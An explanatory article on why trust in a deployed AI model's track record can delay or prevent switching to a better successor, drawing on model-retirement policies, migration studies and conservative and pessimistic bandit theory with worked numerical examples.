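# How accumulated trust in a deployed AI model can keep a better one out of service

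## Why a better model may not replace the one in use

People and organizations give AI models a growing share of routine work, such as answering customers, writing software and sorting documents. Providers release successors every few months, many of them better, and whoever runs the work has to decide whether to switch. The model in use, the *incumbent*, has a *track record*, which is the set of outcomes people observed while it did real work. The newer model that might replace it, the *candidate*, has only test results. A cautious decision maker who gives weight to track records may keep choosing the incumbent even though the candidate would do the job better, an outcome called *lock-in*.

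Two areas of mathematical theory help work out when this kind of caution delays a switch and when it prevents one for good. Researchers who work on conservative bandits study how much a decision maker can experiment without doing much worse than an established option. In safe policy improvement, researchers study what they can learn about a new way of acting from logs of the old one, before anyone tries the new one.

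### Model versions and who replaces them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer fixes when training ends. A model version is one set of weights under one name. According to *Model IDs and versioning* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the weights behind an identifier never change, and every update ships under a new identifier. The software around the weights can still change, including the classifiers that screen requests for safety, so a model already in use may come to behave slightly differently from the system that earned its track record.

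Some model names point to whichever version is newest. In *The next generation of Claude Models*, Anthropic advised customers to use fixed versions in production because it typically moved its pointers within a week of a new release. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the company's chat-latest pointer in August, October and November 2026. A developer who builds on chat-latest lets OpenAI decide when to replace the model, and will never have a long record for any one model.

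The provider also decides which versions stay on offer. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and all requests to that model fail after the retirement date (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give two weeks for previews (*Deprecations*). The deploying organisation picks from the versions the provider offers, and may restrict its staff to a list of permitted models. Users can choose a model if the product has a menu of them; otherwise they can complain or stop using the product. In fields such as medicine, a regulator may have to authorise a product before anyone sells it. The *oversight regime* consists of the rules and bodies, inside or outside a company, that determine which model may go into service.

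Developers now release new versions often. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with at least seven other numbered versions in between, or roughly one every two months. A model that has been in real use for a year is therefore almost always several versions old, and its retirement follows soon after. Anthropic set 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, fourteen months after the date in that model's identifier, and OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

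These retirement dates limit how long an organisation can keep using a model that a provider hosts. They do not apply to an organisation that runs downloadable weights on its own machines. A retirement also does not change how an organisation chooses its next model. It can move to the oldest one still available, for the same reasons that it kept the last one.

### Three things people call trust

Trust is usually defined as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system when the outcome is uncertain, a definition that *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes from Lee and See. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lock-in can happen even when trust in the incumbent is calibrated, because a decision maker who knows exactly how good the incumbent is can still keep it when nobody knows how good the candidate is.

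When people say they kept a model because they trust it, they may mean that they have evidence it works, that they are familiar with it, or that it has already been given permission to do the job. Each makes them less likely to switch to a better model, for a different reason.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a study of how practitioners establish trust, describes what it calls operational trust, in which people rely on a system to the extent that its outputs have had acceptable consequences over time. One respondent pointed to airlines, which for decades have based consequential decisions on optimisation algorithms whose inner workings they cannot see. This kind of trust favours the model in use because only that model has built up a track record. A candidate replacement could catch up faster where people learn sooner whether an output was good. Another respondent contrasted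 real-time recovery from disruptions, where feedback arrives in seconds, with monthly planning, where it takes weeks. A candidate for monthly planning would need far longer to build the same record.

Users who are familiar with the current model know how to phrase requests for it and which of its answers to double-check, and some grow attached to its manner. Anthropic has published guidance for people who value the character and capabilities of a model it is about to retire, and acknowledges on its support page that no strategy fully replicates the experience of a particular model. Users' resistance can cause a switch to fail or prevent it from starting. Part of this resistance is reasonable, since people use a tool better when they know its weak spots. But familiarity can also mislead them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates perceived trust, which rests on users' beliefs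 about a system, from demonstrated trust, which rests on how the system performs in specific situations. Long use of a model can raise perceived trust without any change in the model's performance.

A model cannot be chosen, however good it is, without formal permission from someone with the authority to give it, such as a regulator, a certifier or the company's own risk committee. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, by Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), describes how this works at Verint, whose software supports staff in customer contact centres. Before comparing the quality of models' answers, Verint vetted the models internally for training bias, privacy and compliance risk, licensing, operating cost and availability in every region where customers needed them. This vetting ruled out many models. Buyers may also rely on permission in place of evidence they cannot gather themselves.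 *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification on this ground, with finance, healthcare and food safety as precedents. Buyers who rely on certificates will pass over a model that does not yet have one, whatever its quality.

These three obstacles are worth separating because they have different remedies. More data can settle doubts about a new model's performance, but data alone is not enough to get a permit, and users still have to learn how the model behaves even when both are in place.

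### What counts as lock-in

Old models also stay in service for reasons that have little to do with trust. Rewriting software costs money, an organisation may depend on one vendor, and often nobody has considered whether to switch. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) traces how open-source projects moved away from retired models, and its findings help to tell these causes apart.

Neglect appears to be the most common reason an old model stays in use. Kim estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date, when the old model no longer worked, which is hard to explain as a considered preference for it. (Some of these projects were no longer in active use.) The work of switching varies enormously. The median change was six added lines of code where an application only sends prompts to a model, and nearly 700 where the developers had fine-tuned one (trained it further on their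 own data). Only 8% of migrations went to a different provider, which shows dependence on vendors. Models can still be replaced quickly despite this dependence, since most of the other projects took a newer model from the same company.

A thought experiment separates a lack of evidence from these other causes. Suppose the decision maker learned from a completely reliable source that the candidate is better. Doubt about the candidate would no longer delay the switch, but the code would still need rewriting and the vendor contract would still bind. By this test, the expense of re-testing a product on a new model should be classed under trust, even though it appears in a budget as a switching cost, because the organisation pays it to learn something it does not know.

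Keeping the current model is reasonable when the new one is worse for the job, which happens more often than average scores would lead one to expect. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 benchmark items 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models to distinguish real changes from chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three benchmarks, yet between 5% and 8.3% of the items on each became reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by about four percentage points on both hard mathematics and instruction following. Nearly all of the drop in instruction following disappeared when Xu and Wu scored the answers with more tolerance for surface formatting. A business would therefore have had good reason to wait if its software rejected any reply in the wrong format, but much less reason if its staff read the replies themselves.

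An organisation cannot easily take a model update's gains and avoid its losses. Across five updates within model families, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that predicts which answers will get worse.

A comparison between an old model and a new one can depend on the prompt, the written instructions that an application sends with each task. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a text passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. With one fixed prompt, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a different grading method on the same data, the same switch raised it from 39.0% to 45.1%. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-5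 mini is a worse judge. It may need different instructions, in which case rewriting the prompt could reduce the loss. Yu and colleagues point out, however, that redesigning and re-validating a prompt at every update is expensive.

Keeping the current model is also reasonable when the candidate's advantage is too small to justify the burden of switching. The definition of lock-in therefore needs two conditions: the candidate is better for this particular purpose, and the gain outweighs that burden. People can also switch too readily. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, describe developers who must choose between a new model and "older tried-and-tested models", and warn that when switching seems easy, people overlook subtle changes in behaviour. In their experiment, models played a repeated investment game. When told to maximise profit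 and paired with a partner who returned everything, GPT-4o-mini obtained 70% of the possible profit and the newer o3-mini obtained 40%.

Real cases seldom have a single explanation. Verint's system handled 5.3 million chats a month on Claude 3 Haiku, which Casey and colleagues describe as "field-hardened" in the product. Its output was good enough for the business, but they looked for a successor because it was approaching retirement. Several models gave correct answers more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest estimated accuracy, almost 13 percentage points above the incumbent on the company's own test questions, but it cost more and was unavailable in some of the regions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also more accurate, but too slow. For its main model, Verint chose Qwen3-32B, which was more accurate, cheaper and faster than the incumbent. If that model had long been available, the delay looks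 like lock-in. But a search takes staff time, and Verint had little reason to begin one while the existing system satisfied its customers.

### The chicken-and-egg problem

Part of lock-in comes from missing evidence. A candidate model gets a track record only if someone uses it, but a cautious organisation will use it only if it already has one. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns its money from clicks on a website its engineers have refined over the years. The manager suspects that another design would earn much more, but cannot afford to lose over 10% of current revenue at any point. Ordinary learning algorithms experiment freely at the start and might break that limit, so the manager won't use them, and without experiments the company never finds the better design.

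Tests before deployment only partly solve this circular problem. They provide evidence without real users, but as the mixed results of model updates show, a score on general test questions is weak evidence of how well a model will do one particular job. Zonlex could also send a small share of its visitors to a new page, but Wu and colleagues note that if two options differ only slightly, it can take too long to find out which is better, and a company that stops early gives up the possible gain.

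Suppose a company uses a model to handle customer requests. The incumbent succeeds on 95% of them, a figure the company knows well from long use. A new candidate's true success rate is 97%, which would reduce failures from five to three per hundred requests. But nobody at the company knows this, and as far as the decision maker can tell, the candidate might succeed on 98% of requests or on 90%. If there are no switching costs, no vendor contract stands in the way, and the company is attentive, any remaining reason to keep the incumbent is a matter of trust.

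A *confidence interval* is a range for an unknown quantity, calculated from observed results by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of cases, often 95%. More results make the range narrower, so the incumbent has a narrow interval and a new candidate a wide one. Verint's model selection shows what can happen when a decision maker looks at the lower end of the interval. Casey and colleagues estimated that one candidate, Gemma 3 27B, was slightly more accurate than the incumbent on both of their test sets, but they dropped it because the intervals for the difference extended below zero. Their written procedure called for removing models with a measurable decrease in correctness, but in practice they removed a model for failing to establish an improvement.

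A *bandit* is a decision problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the result of the one chosen. In the example, each customer request is one such choice, and the company learns nothing about the candidate from requests it sends to the incumbent. In a conservative bandit, one arm is an established default, and the total result must never fall below a set fraction of what the default alone would have produced.

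A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation. A deployed model can be treated as a policy, with the customer's request as the situation and the reply as the action. Unlike a single success rate, this description captures that two models will often give the same reply to the same request. The incumbent's logs therefore already contain evidence about the candidate, but they have no results for the candidate's reply when the two models differ.

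## Comparing models by the worst their records allow

A decision maker who distrusts thin evidence can work out the lowest success rate that each model's record makes plausible, then deploy the model for which this rate is highest. The rate is called a *lower confidence bound*, and researchers call the rule pessimism.

Engineers also build such bounds into AI systems. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter for AI agents that learns general rules from users' reports of mistakes. The filter applies a learned rule only if the lower bound on its accuracy clears a threshold. A rule with one success and no errors has a perfect score, but its lower bound at the 5% level is only 22%. After 100 successes and no errors, the bound is 97%.

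This caution is needed because small samples mislead. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated releases in which the candidate was worse than the version in use. One gate accepted a candidate if its observed pass rate was no more than three percentage points below the current version's. With 20 to 200 test items, it accepted between 29% and 42% of these worse candidates. A gate that also estimated the probability of a real decline still accepted 22% to 35%.

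### How many tasks a candidate needs

A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a simple lower bound. If a model succeeded on a share p of n graded tasks, then with 95% confidence its true success rate is at least

p − √(ln 20 / 2n)

The 20 is one divided by the accepted 5% risk of error. The margin after the minus sign shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

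In the earlier example, the company's incumbent succeeds on 95% of customer requests and its candidate would succeed on 97%. Wu and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the average of a long-used default as known, so we treat the incumbent's 95% as exact. A candidate with an observed rate of 97% then passes once its margin is below two percentage points, which takes about 3,750 graded tasks. If its observed rate were 96%, its lead would be half as large and it would need about 15,000. These figures understate how many tasks a candidate needs to pass reliably, because observed rates vary around the true one. A model with a true rate of 97% has only an even chance of passing at 3,750 tasks, and it needs about 5,200 for a 90% chance.

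Much of this burden comes from the choice of formula. Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes as variable as a coin toss, but a model that succeeds 97% of the time has far less variable results. With a bound that uses the observed variance, p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), the same candidate passes after roughly 200 tasks.

That figure is somewhat too low, because the approximation behind it works poorly when failures are few. In 200 tasks the candidate would fail about six times, and a model with a 95% success rate would do that well by luck about one time in eight. Calculating the spread from the incumbent's 95% success rate instead raises the requirement to about 320 tasks. Still, two companies with the same evidence and the same stated confidence level could differ by a factor of ten in how long they wait.

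Running both models on the same tasks also reduces the number of tasks needed, because only those where one model succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. Suppose the candidate alone succeeds on 3% of tasks and the incumbent alone on 1%. About 270 shared tasks are enough to establish the difference, compared with about 520 per model if each is given separate tasks.

In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) tested a gate with a paired bound of this kind in a simulation of credit screening. The software in the simulation proposed changes to its own instructions and checks. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on cases held back for auditing. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check for fewer visible errors in recent cases, it admitted 309 harmful changes.

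The gate also required that a change spoil no more than 0.5% of the cases the old version got right. In the hardest version of one scenario, this rule blocked the correct replacement in half the runs, because the fixed tolerance made no allowance for random noise, which alone could turn some right answers wrong. Akhtyamov used simple programs in place of language models, so the experiment supports the logic of the gate more than any particular error rate.

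### What a longer record does to the comparison

The incumbent's age matters when the company applies the lower bound to both models. A candidate that succeeded on 97% of 500 tasks has a Hoeffding bound of about 0.915. An incumbent that succeeded on 95% of 100 tasks has a bound of about 0.83, so the candidate replaces it. If the incumbent had succeeded on 95% of 10,000 tasks, its bound would be about 0.94 and it would stay, even though its quality is the same. Against this candidate, an incumbent with a 95% success rate would keep its place after more than about 1,240 tasks.

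Other cautious rules have the opposite effect. A company might require the candidate's lower bound to exceed the incumbent's *upper confidence bound*, the highest success rate that the incumbent's record makes plausible. Uncertainty about the incumbent then raises the rate the candidate must beat, and a longer incumbent record reduces that uncertainty. The table gives the number of tasks a candidate needs under each rule, using Hoeffding margins and observed success rates of 97% for the candidate and 95% for the incumbent.

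| Tasks in the incumbent's record | Candidate must beat the incumbent's lower bound | Candidate must beat the incumbent's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | no number is enough |
| 1,000 | 435 | no number is enough |
| 10,000 | 1,440 | 24,900 |
| 100,000 | 2,630 | 5,760 |
| Success rate known exactly | 3,750 | 3,750 |

Under the lower-bound rule, accumulated trust makes the incumbent harder to replace, but a longer record adds nothing once the company knows the incumbent's true rate. Under the upper-bound rule, a newly deployed incumbent is the hardest to replace. Verint's requirement that the whole interval for the difference lie above zero resembles the upper-bound rule in this respect. If a company picks the model with the higher observed average, the length of the record has no direct effect. A long track record therefore protects a model from replacement when the decision maker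 rewards certainty for its own sake, but not in general.

### When the comparison freezes

The table assumes that the candidate can keep collecting graded tasks, but it can't if the company learns about a model only by deploying it. The candidate with 500 tasks loses to the incumbent with 10,000, so every new request goes to the incumbent. The incumbent's bound rises towards 0.95 while the candidate's stays at 0.915. Another 940 tasks would have been enough for the candidate to win, but under the rule it never gets them, and the number it needs grows as the incumbent completes more.

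Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, prove that always picking the option with the highest lower bound can permanently exclude the best one. Their decision maker starts with some logged results for each option, and in the case they construct, the best option has the fewest. If the decision maker does not pick that option at the start, it never picks it later. The probability of this does not shrink over time. When it happens, the *regret*, meaning the performance lost over a period by not having used the best option throughout, grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

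Sentenac and colleagues never let a bound fall below a value it has already reached. If the company instead recalculates the bound from the whole record, an incumbent that gets worse can eventually lose its place, but the longer its record, the longer this takes. If the incumbent's success rate suddenly fell from 95% to 85%, its bound would take about 3,200 more tasks to drop below the waiting candidate's if it had 10,000 tasks on record, and about 46,000 if it had 100,000.

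Users can get stuck with a worse option even without pessimism. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, models people who arrive one at a time, see the results of everyone before them, and choose between two options for their own benefit. An unlucky start can lead all of them to choose the worse option, even if they simply go by the higher average. When the two options are close in quality, the chance of this is at least of the order of one over the square root of the number of initial results per option. Any degree of pessimism leaves a similar risk. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate a percentage for a real market, but it shows that many users acting sensibly won't always find the better product.

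### Why an optimal decision maker may also stop learning

In economics, Rothschild (1974) reached a more surprising version of this result in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, which studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, explain that the seller's best plan includes some experiments with prices, but the seller may never fully learn how demand behaves because experiments cost money.

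Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, restate the result for bandits. The decision maker begins with probabilities for how good each option is, updates them correctly, and values later rewards less than earlier ones. Even when following an optimal plan, the decision maker has a positive probability of never identifying the best option. Rothschild called this *incomplete learning*, and Brezzi and Lai (2000) later generalised the result in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that in a broad class of problems beliefs eventually settle, though not always on the truth, and that learning everything is optimal only in some cases.

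Stopping can make sense when the company expects few further requests. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the candidate succeeds on 98% of requests and a 70% chance that it succeeds on 90%. A trial on 500 requests would almost certainly show which rate is right, since the better version would fail about 10 times and the worse one about 50. On average, the trial causes 13 more failures than using the incumbent would. If the candidate turns out to be the better version, it prevents three failures per hundred requests from then on. Given the 30% chance of that, the expected reduction is 0.9 failures per hundred. The trial therefore reduces total failures on average if the company expects more than about 1,450 further requests.

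Discounting has the same effect as a short future. If each request counts 0.1% less than the one before, all future requests together count as much as 1,000 present ones, and this trial isn't worth running, though a shorter one might be. But a few early failures would lower the 30% estimate, and at some point the expected harm from the next trial request would exceed its expected benefit. The company then stops the trial and gets no further evidence, so a good model that had an unlucky start stays out of service.

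This defence of lock-in depends heavily on how much the decision maker values future rewards. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, distinguishes research traditions that differ on this. One puts identifying the better option above everything else, while others trade learning against immediate reward, either over a fixed number of rounds or with discounting. A decision maker who cares only about the long-run average has no reason to stop testing, because rewards lost during a finite trial don't affect that average.

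A service that handles thousands of requests a day passes the example's break-even point almost at once. Rothschild's result is therefore a weak justification for never trying the candidate there, unless a single failure can do exceptional harm. The lower-bound rule does not take into account how many requests are still to come, so it selects the same model for a busy service as for one about to close.

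Choosing the 95% level also means judging which mistake is worse. Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* analyses the choice between an established treatment with known results and an innovation tried on a limited sample. It compares decision rules by the welfare lost when people get the inferior treatment, so wrongly rejecting the innovation counts as a loss too. In the customer-service example, the Hoeffding rule at 3,750 tasks rejects a better model half the time, and a company that considered both mistakes equally bad would have no reason to accept that.

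### Optimism and its costs

Standard bandit algorithms use the opposite rule, called optimism, and pick the option with the highest upper confidence bound. An option with little evidence has a wide confidence interval, so its upper bound is high and the algorithm tries it. If the option performs poorly, the interval narrows, its upper bound falls, and the algorithm picks another.

An optimistic company would try the new model at once. Suppose the incumbent has succeeded on 95% of 10,000 tasks, and the candidate has no record but would succeed on 90%. The candidate's upper bound would fall below the incumbent's after about 390 requests, by which point it would have failed about 19 more times than the incumbent would have. A candidate that succeeds on 97% of tasks would avoid that many failures, compared with the incumbent, in fewer than 1,000 requests.

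Optimism has to be fairly extreme to work reliably. Banihashem and colleagues show that users who rely on intervals of any fixed confidence level still have some chance of settling on the worse option, although that chance falls exponentially as the intervals widen. The standard algorithms avoid this by gradually widening the intervals as rounds accumulate. Only a small fraction of users need to be optimists, because their choices produce the evidence that everyone else needs. Banihashem and colleagues assume that all users see all results. Companies with private logs don't see each other's results, so early adopters of an AI model help others only to the extent that they publish what they find.

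Whether optimism or pessimism works better depends on how long the choice will apply. Sentenac and colleagues find that, in the worst case, pessimism's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while optimism's grows only with the square root of that number. But pessimism does better when there are few rounds compared with the logged data and most of the data concern one option, because an optimist uses those rounds to experiment and has no time left to benefit from the results. The researchers' algorithm starts close to pessimism and explores more over time, within an exploration budget that limits possible losses.

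Some AI services already choose models optimistically, by the best their records allow. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) presents a router, which sends each request to one of several language models using an upper-bound rule and a ceiling on average cost. After a short phase of compulsory trials, the router found the right use for a newly added model within about 142 requests. The test used benchmark prompts, so poor answers harmed nobody, and the ceiling limited spending rather than bad answers.

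Taberner-Miller's router also lets old results fade. At a discount of 0.3% per request, a result keeps only about 5% of its weight after 1,000 requests. If a router compares models by the best their records allow, fading leads it to retry an idle model, because the model's interval widens until it is chosen again. But if the router compares them by the worst their records allow, fading makes an idle candidate even harder to choose, since the candidate loses what record it had while the incumbent's is refreshed every day.

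### How far the premises hold for AI models

Permanent freezing requires that all evidence come from deployment, which is only partly true for AI models. A company can grade a candidate's answers without showing them to customers. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that starts with data containing every model's result for every request, and only later learns from the chosen model alone. Wu and colleagues report that a decision maker who sees the results of all options can guarantee doing almost as well as the default with practically no loss in performance. However, only deployment can supply outcomes that no grader can judge from an answer, such as whether a customer comes back or a monthly plan works out.

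The formulas also treat a candidate as a complete unknown, though some information about it is usually available. *RouteProfile* (2026) notes that new models lack a history of graded requests but often come with technical reports and model cards, which are developers' summaries of a model's properties. It uses these documents to estimate where a model will do well. ParetoBandit can likewise use older test results as a starting estimate, with an adjustable weight. Such information shortens the wait if it is favourable, but it may not be. Updates often make some answers reliably worse, so a company cannot simply credit a candidate with its predecessor's record.

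The choice of statistical formula can determine whether any candidate model completes its trial before it is out of date. A company that grades 50 answers a day needs 75 days to reach 3,750, and at the recent pace of releases a newer version will probably have appeared by then. With the variance-aware formula, which requires 320 answers, the company would finish in about a week.

The standard of success can change as well. When Akhtyamov graded past cases under a rule that no longer applied, the gate rejected every candidate because correct adaptations looked like errors. Change does not reliably fix incomplete learning either. In Keskin and Zeevi's model of a seller who adjusts a price, small fluctuations in demand can leave the seller stuck, and only a fast enough drift in the right direction ends the problem. Discarding old data works better there, but every sale in that model gives some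 information about the same unknown quantity, whereas using one AI model may reveal very little about another.

Retiring the incumbent ends a freeze because it removes that model from the comparison. But the lower-bound rule also favours longer records among the remaining models, so a company that follows it through several retirements may stay a version or two behind.

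## Conservative bandits: how much trial a loss allowance permits

The lower-bound rule requires proof that a candidate is better before anyone uses it. A company can instead decide in advance how much performance it is willing to lose while trying alternatives, and experiment up to that limit. Zonlex's limit is 10% of revenue, and Wu and colleagues work out how much experimentation that allows.

Under this kind of limit, each request that the incumbent handles allows slightly more testing of the candidate, so the incumbent's good results help the candidate get tested.

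### The constraint and the budget

The *loss allowance*, α, is the share of the incumbent's performance that the decision maker is willing to risk. Write μ0 for the incumbent's success rate, and μ(s) for the true success rate of whichever model handles request number s. Wu and colleagues' constraint is then

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ0 · t, for every t

The left side is the expected number of successes from the models the company actually used. The right side is the required minimum, a fixed share of the successes expected had the incumbent handled every request. The *exploration budget* is the left side minus the right. Each request the incumbent handles adds μ0 to the left side and (1 − α)μ0 to the right, so the budget grows by αμ0. A candidate reduces the budget only if its success rate is below (1 − α)μ0, so one that is slightly worse than the incumbent still adds to it.

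In the customer-service example, the incumbent succeeds on 95% of requests. With an allowance of 1%, each request it handles adds 0.0095 of a success to the budget. A failed trial request subtracts 0.9405, the amount 99 incumbent requests add, so the company can run its first trial at the hundredth request.

A percentage loss allowance that suits revenue may be far too generous for a reliable model. Zonlex's 10% would let the success rate in the example fall from 95% to 85.5%, almost tripling the failures. Even 1% would let failures rise from 5 to 5.95 per hundred requests, an increase of about a fifth. For a model that seldom fails, it is therefore better to choose α by calculating how many failures it would permit.

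### How Conservative UCB spends the budget

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a budget check to the standard optimistic rule. For each request it goes through four steps:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the success rate of each alternative, using all results so far. (The basic version takes the incumbent's rate as known.)
2. Find the option with the highest upper confidence bound.
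3. Calculate the lowest plausible budget if that option handles the request. For this purpose, count every past trial and the new one at the lower end of the option's interval.
4. If the result is zero or more, use the option. Otherwise use the incumbent, which adds αμ0 to the budget.

The algorithm therefore uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try, and pessimistic estimates to check whether the loss allowance permits it yet. The constraint holds at every request as long as the confidence intervals contain the true rates. Wu and colleagues set the intervals so that they contain the true rates with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a risk of error that the user chooses.

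In the third step, the algorithm revalues old trials. It initially gives the first few no credit, because a handful of results is compatible with a very low success rate. As good results accumulate, the lower bound on the success rate rises, and the algorithm applies the new bound to the early trials too, which restores part of the loss allowance they used.

A permanent freeze is impossible under this rule if α is above zero. The budget grows with every request the incumbent handles, so a candidate that might still be the best option always gets another turn. If α is zero, the budget never grows, and the candidate gets a turn only if its lower bound already reaches the incumbent's success rate. The lower-bound rule is therefore the special case in which the company will risk nothing.

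### What caution costs

The regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0)

where n is the number of requests, K is the number of alternatives, and L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with n. An unconstrained optimistic algorithm already has the first term. The second is the price of the constraint, and it doubles when the company halves its allowance. Since the first term grows much faster with n, the price of caution becomes a small part of the total in a service that runs for long enough.

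Wu and colleagues also prove that for any method that respects the constraint, there are some success rates at which its regret is at least K/((16e + 8)αμ0), or roughly K/(51αμ0). The proof assumes noisier results than a plain success or failure. With one candidate and an allowance of 1%, the bound is about two lost successes, too few for a company to notice. It is still useful because it rises with K and 1/α in the same way as the algorithm's own regret, so a better method could improve only on constants and on the factor L. The bound applies even to a company that checks the constraint only once, at the end.

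A manager might prefer to build up the whole loss budget before experimenting, a plan that Wu and colleagues analyse under the name BudgetFirst. The company uses only the incumbent until the budget covers the worst total loss that an ordinary bandit algorithm could cause over the whole planning period, and then runs that algorithm without restriction. This loss is of the order of √n, and the company needs 1/(αμ0) incumbent requests to cover each unit of it. Leaving out constant factors, a company planning for a million requests with a 1% allowance would send about 250,000 of them to the incumbent before its first trial. BudgetFirst multiplies the ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ0), whereas Conservative UCB adds a separate term to it. Conservative UCB does better because it acts on results as they arrive, and most trials turn out far better than the worst case.

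Caution also sacrifices little when the incumbent is nearly as good as the best alternative, because each request sent to the incumbent to rebuild the budget then loses very little. In a more detailed version of the bound, the penalty stays small even for a tiny α if the incumbent is close to the best and the other options are clearly poor, because the algorithm drops the poor ones quickly.

Wu and colleagues simulated five options, a default with an average reward of 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α at 10%, the required average is 0.45, so one use of the default, which averages 0.05 above that, offsets one use of a poor option, which averages 0.05 below it. In runs of 10,000 rounds, regret increased as they lowered α to tighten the constraint. In longer runs with α fixed at 10%, Conservative UCB did almost as well as the unconstrained algorithm. A competing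 method that guarantees the constraint only for the final round had low regret, but it broke the constraint early on. That freedom to explore early is an advantage in practice, although it doesn't show up in the worst-case theory.

### The customer-service example

Suppose first that the company counts every request sent to the candidate as a failure. The constraint then caps the candidate's share of requests at α. With an allowance of 1%, the candidate gets at most one request in a hundred, however well it performs.

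Giving credit for results changes this completely. Suppose the candidate has handled m requests and succeeded on 97% of them. With the simple Hoeffding bound used earlier, the budget check records a shortfall of

√(m · ln 20 / 2) − g·m, where g = 0.97 − (1 − α) · 0.95

The first part is the charge for uncertainty, and g is the candidate's lead over the required minimum. The shortfall grows at first, reaches a peak of (ln 20 / 2)/(4g), and then shrinks as the lead outweighs the uncertainty. The incumbent has to cover only the peak, at αμ0 per request, so the number of incumbent requests needed to fund the whole trial is about

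(ln 20 / 2) / (4 · g · αμ0)

With α at 1%, g is 0.0295 and the shortfall peaks at 12.7 successes, after about 430 trial requests. About 1,300 incumbent requests build up enough allowance to cover it. After that, the candidate's own results permit its further use, and it takes over all the traffic. A service with 1,000 requests a day reaches that point in under two days.

With α at 0.1%, the incumbent has to handle about 19,000 requests. Cutting the allowance tenfold makes the wait fourteen times as long, because it also reduces the candidate's lead over the minimum. The busy service now waits about 20 days, and a company with 50 requests a day would wait more than a year. With α at zero, no number of incumbent requests is enough.

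The incumbent fails on two more requests per hundred than the candidate would, so the delay also causes about 27 avoidable failures at a loss allowance of 1% and about 380 at 0.1%.

The same procedure limits the damage if the candidate is worse than the incumbent. If its true success rate is 90%, the upper bound on that rate drops below 95% after about 600 trial requests, and the algorithm stops using it. By then the candidate has caused about 30 extra failures in roughly 6,300 total requests, when the allowance would have permitted 60.

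These figures use a simplified interval. The published algorithm takes longer because its intervals must hold at every request simultaneously, and they also allow for noisier rewards than success or failure. With the simplest interval Wu and colleagues propose, a 5% risk of error, and the same 1% allowance, the number of incumbent requests rises from 1,300 to nearly 60,000.

### Better accounting shortens the wait

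In simulations of Conservative UCB, the loss limit itself hardly restrained exploration. Most of the delay arose because the algorithm pessimistically undervalued the trials it had already made. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) showed this by simulating a version that could check the constraint against the true success rates, which had almost the same regret as an algorithm with no constraint.

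They then changed the budget check so that it starts from the rewards the trials actually produced and subtracts a single margin for luck. Also, when the most promising option is too risky, their algorithm now looks for another promising one that fits the budget before falling back on the default. They tested both changes on problems with ten options, an allowance of 5% and a million rounds. The new check alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice of options alone cut it by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. These results come from the problem, out of 70, on which the new method had the smallest advantage.

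Du, Wang and Huang (2021) simplify the check further in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*. They add up the rewards received so far, assume the next trial will earn nothing, and allow it if the total would still meet the minimum. This needs no confidence interval because the constraint applies to the rewards actually received rather than the true rates. In the customer-service example, the incumbent would have to handle only about 150 requests on average with a 1% allowance, and about 1,700 with a 0.1% allowance.

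Du and colleagues can guarantee the limit, but only because their default option returns a known amount each time, as a bank deposit does. A model that succeeds on 95% of requests overall will do worse on some days. A company that uses this check with such an incumbent gets the shorter wait, but the limit holds only on average.

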